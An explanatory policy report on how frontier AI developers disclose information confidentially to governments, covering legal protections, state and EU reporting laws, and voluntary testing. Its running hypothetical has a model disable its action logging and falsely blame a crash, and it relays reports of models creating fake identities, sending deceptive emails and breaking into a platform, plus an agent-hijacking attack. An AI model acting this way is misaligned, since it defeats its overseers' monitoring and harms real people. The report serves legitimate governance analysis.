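# Confidential disclosure from AI developers to governments, and what is withheld

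## What is a confidential disclosure channel, and what can it protect?

A confidential disclosure channel is an arrangement by which a company gives a public authority information that the authority agrees not to publish. Many industries have such channels. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that drug makers must let inspectors into their production sites and that tax authorities can demand a firm's financial records. More recently, governments have begun to set up channels for frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines these developers more precisely, by whether their models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

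The channels exist because developers know things that officials do not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, and much of this stays inside the company. Once a model is on sale, officials can also learn about it from users who complain, researchers who probe it and competitors who take it apart. They have no such sources for internal use, meaning a developer's own use of a model, including one it has not released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that this makes the problem different in kind, because regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them, and may lack the authority to obtain the facts that would establish their jurisdiction.

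In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a model that it has not released, and its engineers use the model to write code. During a safety test, the model switches off the program that logs its actions. When its operators ask about the gap in the log, it replies that the program crashed. The engineers run the test fifty times and see the same behaviour in four runs. Some of them conclude that the model deceives its operators, while others blame a badly built test. Nobody outside the company knows about the test.

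### Who hears about the finding

The developer can tell the public, tell only a government, or tell nobody.

Developers usually tell the public about a model's tests, risks and safeguards in a system card, a document published with the model. An unreleased model normally has none, so there is no obvious place to publish the deception finding, but a developer can still disclose it in another document. In a risk report of August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model that it does not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A developer can also show an outside reviewer a fuller version of a document than it gives the public. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, while the public got a redacted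 version.

Deciding what should go to a government alone takes judgement. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to sort this information. It proposes that facts about how a developer builds a model (its architecture, computing power, training data and training objectives) go only to government, because competitors could exploit them. Test results, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. The deception finding would be shared with these wider groups, since the paper lists evidence that a system can deceive among the things to share, but the training method that might explain the deception would go only to government. The paper acknowledges that the two categories overlap. This matters in the invented case because an expert who sees the four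 bad runs but not the training objective may be unable to tell which group of engineers is right.

The company withholds everything else. Withholding, in the broad sense, means not passing on information one has, and it includes redaction, delay, vagueness and choosing not to investigate. Much of it is lawful, and some is sensible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies have legitimate reasons not to disclose information about training data, including intellectual property and model security. For internal models, the proposals favour disclosure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists four kinds of information that developers could share: the models' capabilities, how the company uses them, their safety measures and their governance.

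### Five protections that go by the name of confidentiality

Suppose the developer sends an agency a report of the finding, along with a memo in which its lawyers consider whether the company has broken any law. An official promises to keep both confidential. The promise could refer to any of five separate protections, and a company that has one may lack the other four.

A public-records exemption keeps a document held by government out of reach of freedom-of-information requests. A good example is in the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, which governs company reports of cyberattacks and contains some version of all five protections. It exempts those reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from every state and local equivalent. With such an exemption, a journalist who asks the agency for the deception report gets nothing. But the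 exemption covers only requests for records, so it does not stop the agency from passing the report to a prosecutor or give the company a defence if somebody sues.

Privilege is a legal right to keep a document out of court proceedings. The most relevant kind covers communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, so it would protect the memo but not the test logs. A client who voluntarily shows a privileged document to an outsider generally loses the right, and nearly all the US appeals courts that have considered the matter treat the government as an outsider. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (2012) binds federal courts in California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for the heirs of Superman's creators in a long dispute over rights to the character, wanted federal prosecutors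 to investigate a former employee who had taken his files. The prosecutors sent him a subpoena and a letter promising not to give the documents to private parties unless a law or court order required it. He handed over all the documents without redaction, and D.C. Comics, his opponent in a civil suit, promptly requested them. The court ruled that he had waived the privilege towards everyone despite the letter, and that any broader rule would have to come from Congress.

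In some areas, Congress has provided that sharing privileged material with the government does not waive the privilege. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It?* quotes one such provision, which covers banks that give material to their supervisors. The cyberattack statute has a similar clause. Without such a clause, the developer's lawyers would have good reason to withhold their memo, whatever the official had promised.

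A use restriction limits what an authority may do with a report. Under the U.S. Code, no federal, state or local government may regulate a company, or take enforcement action against it, based on information obtained solely through a cyberattack report. An agency that learns the same facts from another source can act on them. The restriction also does not apply where an agency expressly accepts these reports to satisfy its own reporting rules, and officials may use a report to investigate and prosecute crimes arising from the incident. Another clause keeps the report, and drafts the company wrote solely to prepare it, out of evidence in any court. Records the company made for other reasons stay open to discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. If the deceptive model later did harm and a victim sued, a rule like this would keep the report out of evidence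 but not the logs of the fifty runs.

A safe harbour protects those who report from liability or penalty under stated conditions. People often confuse it with a use restriction, but aviation has both. Pilots and others can report their own mistakes to a programme described in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a circular from the US aviation regulator. Under the use restriction, the FAA will not use the report in an enforcement action, though it may still prove the violation from other evidence, such as radar data. If it does, the safe harbour spares the person a fine or suspension, provided the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, came after five years without a proven violation, and was reported to the programme in writing within ten days. The cyberattack statute protects much less. It bars only lawsuits based solely on the act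 of filing, so a shareholder could not sue the developer for having sent the report, but a suit over the harm could still proceed. Kolt and colleagues suggest wider safe harbours for AI, modelled on environmental and financial regulation.

Anonymity hides who made the report. In US aviation, reports go to NASA rather than to the regulator, the FAA. Unless a report concerns a crime or an accident, NASA removes identifying details before the FAA sees the text, and returns the slip with the reporter's name without keeping a copy. Anonymity is easier to preserve among many pilots than among the handful of frontier developers, and Kolt and colleagues warn that readers may recognise a developer from the tests it ran. They propose giving the developer's name to the government but withholding it from other companies and outside experts.

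None of the five deals directly with an official who passes the finding to a competitor. The *Trade Secrets Act*, a US criminal statute, covers that case. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of the job. The act does not cover ordinary state employees, and it punishes a leak only after the secret is out.

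For the invented finding, the protections work out as follows.

| Protection | Publication on request | Private lawsuit | Penalty or prosecution | Leak to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-records exemption | Prevents it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Privilege | Little effect by itself | Keeps out the lawyers' memo, if no waiver; the logs come in | Same limits; the agency has already read the memo | No effect |
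| Use restriction | No effect | Keeps out the report only if the rule extends to courts | Bars use of the report, usually with an exception for crimes | No effect |
| Safe harbour | No effect | Depends on whether it covers civil claims | Removes the penalty if the developer meets the conditions | No effect |
| Anonymity | Hides the name, not the finding | Makes the defendant harder to identify | Hinders it only if the authority lacks the name too | Hides the name, not the technique |

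California's frontier AI law, to take the nearest real example, grants the exemption but no privilege rule, use restriction or safe harbour.

### Kinds of channel

Some channels are mandatory and others voluntary, which affects both the pressure to report and the protections available. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a disclosure made under compulsion does not automatically waive privilege, but it counted Toberoff's as voluntary even though he had received a subpoena, because nobody had threatened him with contempt of court. A developer that volunteers a finding may end up with less protection than one that waits for an order. Legislatures can instead give voluntary disclosures more protection. Another part of the U.S. Code shields information about critical infrastructure, including the identity of the company that sends it, only if the company submits it voluntarily.

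Channels also differ in what triggers disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes one-way incident reporting, triggered by a defined event, from continuing exchange, in which a developer might brief an agency on preliminary test results. The Forum, an industry body, would leave near misses and early warnings mostly to voluntary sharing. This is convenient for its members, but the reason it gives is fair: broad reporting duties could overwhelm officials with trivial reports.

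Whether the deception finding would be reported could depend on the type of channel. A developer has to file an event report only if the event meets certain conditions, called a reporting threshold. This finding might not meet one, because nobody was harmed and the behaviour appeared in a test. California, for example, does not count deception that emerges in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A periodic assessment, such as a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use, has no such threshold and could include the finding, perhaps as one line among many. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues more generally that event-based disclosure captures failures but not the operations that led to them.

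Direct access lets officials test the model themselves, so they could rerun the fifty trials instead of relying on the company's description. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with developers, and a US presidential order asks companies for previews of powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But a request tied to release may not cover a model that the company keeps for itself.

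### Three borderline cases

An outside evaluator may see more than any government does. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and much non-public information. The companies decided which of that information METR could disclose, and any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving anything. An evaluator under a non-disclosure agreement is not a public authority, so it cannot order a developer to do anything, and its duty of confidentiality comes from a contract whose terms the parties choose. Disclosure to an evaluator falls outside the definition of a confidential disclosure channel unless the evaluator's findings go on to a government.

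When an employee takes the deception finding to a regulator, the result is similar, because an authority learns something and does not publish it. California exempts such reports from its public-records law, as it does the company's own. But the company did not provide the information and may not know that the regulator has it. Whistleblowing is better understood as a check on the channel, because it can show officials what the company's own report left out.

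Some companies share information only with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The contract restricts their use of what they receive to safety and security. This arrangement is not a disclosure channel in the sense meant here, because no government authority receives the information. The Forum says it is exploring how to share with governments, which would make the arrangement a disclosure channel.

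### The case for secrecy and the case against

Supporters of confidential channels argue mainly that they make developers more candid. The Frontier Model Forum holds that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear penalties, lawsuits or helping competitors, and a developer unsure what its four bad runs mean has good reason to fear publicity about them. A full account of the finding might also reveal how the company trains its models, or show an attacker how to make a model evade its logs. Critics reply that secrecy prevents the public from judging the developer or the officials who are supposed to watch it. In the United States, even the rules have been kept secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that by September 2026 the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Critics also object that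 confidential reports can give false reassurance. *An Economy of AI Agents* compares AI developers to financial firms that game their stress tests, and suggests that developers might have considerable room to manipulate what they share. If a quarterly summary mentioned "one anomalous test result, since resolved", the developer could say that the government knew, and no outsider could check what the government had been told.

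## What must developers report to governments by law?

Three American states and the European Union require frontier developers to report some information to a public authority. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, was the first of the three state laws. New York and Illinois then copied much of its wording, including its definition of what a developer has to report.

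### Incident reports in California

SB 53 sets up two flows of confidential information. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send Cal OES periodic summaries of the risks from internal use. The California Legislature counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

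- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

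A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight.

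These definitions leave out events that a government would surely want to know about. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell Cal OES. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four categories require actual harm, and that governments would presumably want to know before mass harm occurs.

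Deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report before anyone comes to harm, and only if it meets several conditions at once. In the hypothetical case, the model switched off its log and blamed a crash. If the engineers designed their safety test to draw out such behaviour, the finding is exempt. If the model did the same thing during ordinary coding work, the exemption would not apply, but the developer would still have to decide whether the model had deceived anyone or merely made an error, and whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer's engineers disagree about that. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot settle such questions without more information, which incident reporting is supposed to produce. Their example is the break-in at Hugging Face, an AI platform, by OpenAI's models in July 2026, which they think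 the company may have had no duty to report. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has called the gap a mistake.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must warn an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police, within 24 hours. This authority doesn't have to be Cal OES.

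The report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. The law does not require logs, a cause or a remedy. A developer that learns more afterwards may amend its report but does not have to.

### Summaries of internal use

Every three months, whether or not there has been an incident, a large developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies Cal OES in writing.

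SB 53 does not say what an assessment must cover or how much of it the summary must include, and a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of duty, without minimum requirements, gives companies a reason to skip assessments or do them less rigorously.

SB 53 also requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework has to address internal use, including models that circumvent oversight. The developer has to comply with it, so a company that promised quarterly assessments and then stopped making them would be breaking the law. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. This ban is not limited to public statements, so it should cover a summary that uses bland wording to hide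 a serious finding. Proving that a summary was misleading would be hard, since the Attorney General would need to know what the company had found.

### Who may read the reports

Incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The Legislature's stated reason is that publishing them could endanger people or make an incident harder to handle. Cal OES must also limit access to internal-use assessments to staff with a specific need to know.

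Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports and employee reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. SB 53 does not list internal-use summaries among the documents they may share. It does not expressly forbid Cal OES from sharing them, but the omission, together with the need-to-know rule, gives a cautious official good reason not to. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information about national security, and the federal government is usually better placed than a state to act on it.

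From January 2027, Cal OES must report each year to the Legislature and the Governor on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form. The Attorney General must do the same for employee reports. CalMatters observed that readers will not learn which models pose a threat. Cal OES's annual report does not have to cover the internal-use summaries. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the Cal OES web page that directs developers to a secure filing portal, gives no count of filings, so it is unclear how many have arrived so far.

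SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish, such as frameworks and system cards, where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law does not empower Cal OES to demand that text. The redaction rule does not cover confidential filings, but a company that writes its own summary seldom needs to redact it.

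### Employee reports and penalties

Officials may also hear from the developer's staff. SB 53 forbids a developer to prevent a "covered employee" from reporting a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, or to punish the employee for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

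The weak point is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the San Francisco Public Press, late amendments excluded thousands of low- and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers, outside partners and board members. An engineer who used the deceptive model to write code and noticed the gap in the log might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but a developer can leave a danger unreported without committing a violation.

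A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident or send a compliant summary, makes a misleading statement, or does not follow its own framework. The maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company in this category. Only the Attorney General can sue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

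Enforcement also requires someone to notice the violation. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish. The group could check for them because they should have been public, but nobody outside the state government could check for a missing quarterly summary. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the expert report behind the law, told CalMatters that the law's effect depends heavily on the agencies that enforce it and on their resources. When the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited unfair-competition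 and nuisance law, not SB 53.

Developers get little protection beyond the records exemption. SB 53 does not restrict how the government may use reports, so the Attorney General could use an incident report as evidence that a developer had ignored its own framework. It also contains no privilege rule, so a plaintiff could seek a copy from the developer in discovery. One clause resembles a safe harbour but only changes which rule a developer must follow. It lets Cal OES designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent, and a developer that follows the federal rule then complies with California's. The federal rule need not require any report to California, so a developer could comply in full without Cal OES receiving a report.

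### How the bill changed in 2025

The version of SB 53 that the Assembly considered in July 2025 would have required large developers to publish on their websites any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By September, the bill instead required them to send Cal OES a confidential summary of these assessments. The bill could have kept the assessments confidential while still requiring developers to submit them in full.

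The definition of a reportable incident also narrowed. Under the July text, developers had to report theft of model weights whether or not anyone was hurt, loss of control if it caused financial loss or property damage, and deception even if it wasn't shown to increase catastrophic risk. The final text covers theft and loss of control only if they result in death or bodily injury, and deception only if it is shown to increase catastrophic risk.

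The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September analysis that the bill's supporters had narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. According to the analysis, they also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The July text would have required developers to disclose any limits they placed on what outside evaluators could tell the public or government officials. The final law requires them to disclose only the extent to which evaluators took part. A developer can therefore forbid an evaluator to tell officials about a finding, and need not disclose the ban.

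Some of the changes strengthened the bill. Legislators lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. They also extended incident reporting to frontier developers of any revenue and added the question about whether an incident involved internal use.

### New York and Illinois

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the three state laws as sharing one regulatory template. New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a different one. It defined a safety incident, in the words of the New York State Senate, as one providing "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so an incident could qualify without causing harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would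 amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 both use California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word.

New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, and the period starts at different points. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts from when a developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official name of SB 315, also uses the reasonable-belief test. California counts from "discovering" the incident, which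 leaves a developer some room to argue that it had not discovered one while its engineers still disagreed about whether it had occurred. All three laws define an incident the same way, so the shorter deadlines do not extend reporting to events that California's definition excludes.

New York gives officials the broadest power to share what they receive. A new office within its Department of Financial Services collects both internal-use summaries and incident reports, and may pass either to other government bodies. Whatever it passes on stays exempt from New York's records law. Illinois's sharing clause, like California's, covers incident reports but not internal-use summaries. However, incident reports in Illinois go directly to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who can therefore sue without waiting for a referral.

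The New York text appears to contain a drafting error. Its records exemption covers internal-use assessments made under section 1421, but the duty to send summaries of them is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption to the summaries anyway, though a journalist seeking them could argue that it doesn't cover them.

Only Illinois requires audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see the full text of everything the developer has published in redacted form, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on site and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the same copy to the state. Officials may ask for access to the report, but the developer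 can still redact it, so the auditor will know more than the government does.

The audit tests compliance only with the section of the act that covers frameworks, published reports and internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents is in another section, but an auditor could still examine compliance with it indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the developer must follow its framework. New York's final law has no audits or whistleblower protections, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. Illinois protects the same narrow class of safety staff as California, and lets them report to the emergency agency too.

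New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's law includes a privilege rule, a use restriction or a safe harbour for developers that report. Both rule out private lawsuits based on a violation of the act, but a person harmed by a model could still sue on other grounds. New York's law has two provisions that California's lacks. Its office can write rules that require more than the current short and plain statement, including information gathered after an incident, and a New York developer that reports under an equivalent federal rule must send the state a copy.

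### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers to provide information both before and after something goes wrong. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that condition. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. An incident can count as serious if it leads to a death, severe harm to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

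A Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, fills in the details. Signatories give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. It describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and the developer's reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable, and the public may get only a summary. An incident report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, so a signatory would have to report it even if no one was hurt, which California's law does not require.

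The reports' content is also more demanding. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists a timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause. The developer sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

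This law is also weakest on models that stay inside the company. The Model Report is due when a developer puts a model on the market, and the act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The deception finding would belong in a Model Report if the developer decided to release the model. Otherwise, the AI Office might never learn of it.

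Article 78 of the act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. Requests for documents still fall under the EU's general access rules, which let an institution withhold documents to protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. Article 78 also allows for criminal proceedings and official warnings, and it does not stop the Commission from using a company's report against that company.

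Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena see this as an opportunity for the United States, because the AI Office may soon hold information useful to American public safety. Under such an agreement, the US federal government could receive a report that an American developer made to the EU, even if it could not receive the summary that the developer filed with California.

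Most of the leading Western developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the act, but it has to show its compliance in some other way. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Code binds only the companies that sign it, so it doesn't oblige the AI Office to publish the reports it receives or say how many it has received.

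| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Recipient | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California incident report | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Date, reasons, short statement, any link to internal use | Cal OES | Records exemption |
| New York incident report | Same definition | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Same as California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Records exemption, which also covers copies sent to other agencies |
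| Illinois incident report | Same definition | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Same as California | Emergency agency and Attorney General | Records exemption |
| Internal-use summary, all three states | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | A summary, with no set contents | Cal OES, the New York office or the Illinois emergency agency | Records exemption and restricted access |
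| EU incident report under the Code | Serious incident, including theft of weights | 2 to 15 days, then updates and a final report | Timeline, harm, causes, corrective actions | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty of confidence under Article 78 |
| EU Model Report under the Code | Release of a model with systemic risk | By the time of release | Tests, risks, safeguards, reasons for release | AI Office | Duty of confidence under Article 78 |

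### China

China's reporting duties concern a model's output more than its capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, Article 14 of the country's 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires providers to remove unlawful content promptly, retrain the model where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media require timely reports to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The Institute adds that the interim measures are not directly tied to catastrophic risks. As the Institute describes them, neither set of rules would require a developer to report an internal finding that an unreleased model had deceived its engineers.

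## What do developers share with governments voluntarily?

For about fifteen months, the US federal government required confidential reports from companies training very large AI models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed the requirement under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry. Any company that trained or planned to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California later adopted, had to tell the Commerce Department about the project, its protection of the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. The department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as the law firm Ropes & Gray recounts, and since then developers have largely decided for themselves what to tell the federal government about their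 models.

### What company policies promise

Some developers have put promises to governments in their published safety policies. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 policy that it would "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and if sharing would help the development of safe AI. The information "may include" test results and plans for reducing the risk. Google DeepMind decides whether the risk is material and whether telling officials would help. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic made a firmer promise that it "will notify" a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard ones, but it did not specify what the notice would contain.

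Neither promise clearly covers the deception finding in the hypothetical case. Both depend on a model crossing a threshold, and the thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. The model that switched off its log in four of fifty runs might be no more capable than its predecessor.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 per cent. The criteria set a high bar for a young industry, and they cover risk management as a whole, so a low score does not mean that a company tells governments little. The study's findings about wording are more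 relevant here. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as serious as pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final say. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

State law may encourage this vagueness. California's SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own published policy. A policy that says only that the company "may" inform the government is hard to break, so the company's lawyers have good reason to prefer "may" to "will".

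### Model access as a form of disclosure

A developer can also let officials test the model. Testers may find behaviour that the developer never noticed, so officials do not rely entirely on what the developer knows or is willing to disclose. But testers see only the version the developer gives them, usually shortly before release, and they may learn nothing about what the developer's engineers saw during training.

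The main testing body in the United States has been the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, major developers have signed voluntary agreements that let CAISI test models before release for national-security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. UK AISI has similar arrangements.

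OpenAI described its work with both institutes in a September 2025 post. CAISI had received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. An attacker could have combined them with a hijacking attack, in which hostile text that the agent reads changes what it does, to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI wrote that it fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails, along with unpublished details of the safeguards, and the institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

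This is good evidence that access can turn up problems a company has missed. However, the account comes from the company itself, which published it after the repairs, and it covers flaws that everyone could recognise as flaws. A company looks competent when it fixes a security hole, but the deception finding has no such fix, and the engineers disagree about whether it is a problem.

The two institutes now differ sharply in what they publish. In late 2024 they released joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and in autumn 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News. In August 2026 Congress began asking why the centre no longer published its reports on how safely certain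 AI systems were performing.

UK AISI still publishes its findings, including some that embarrass both the developers and itself. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the institute disclosed 19 unauthorised actions that models took against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards, and its researchers admitted they did not fully understand why the models had moved on to real targets. GitHub also knew about the activity, so the institute might not have been able to keep it quiet for long. But it named the models and the number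 of actions within weeks, which suggests that a testing body can publish unwelcome findings about developers that give it access voluntarily.

### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a second federal route for access to models. Less than two weeks earlier he had declined to sign a very similar draft, which would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. The signed version allows up to 30 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

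The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' ability in cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", the organisations that get the model early to strengthen their defences, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or approval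 for new models.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that deceives its operators but is mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The deception finding could therefore fall outside the framework even if the company planned to release the model.

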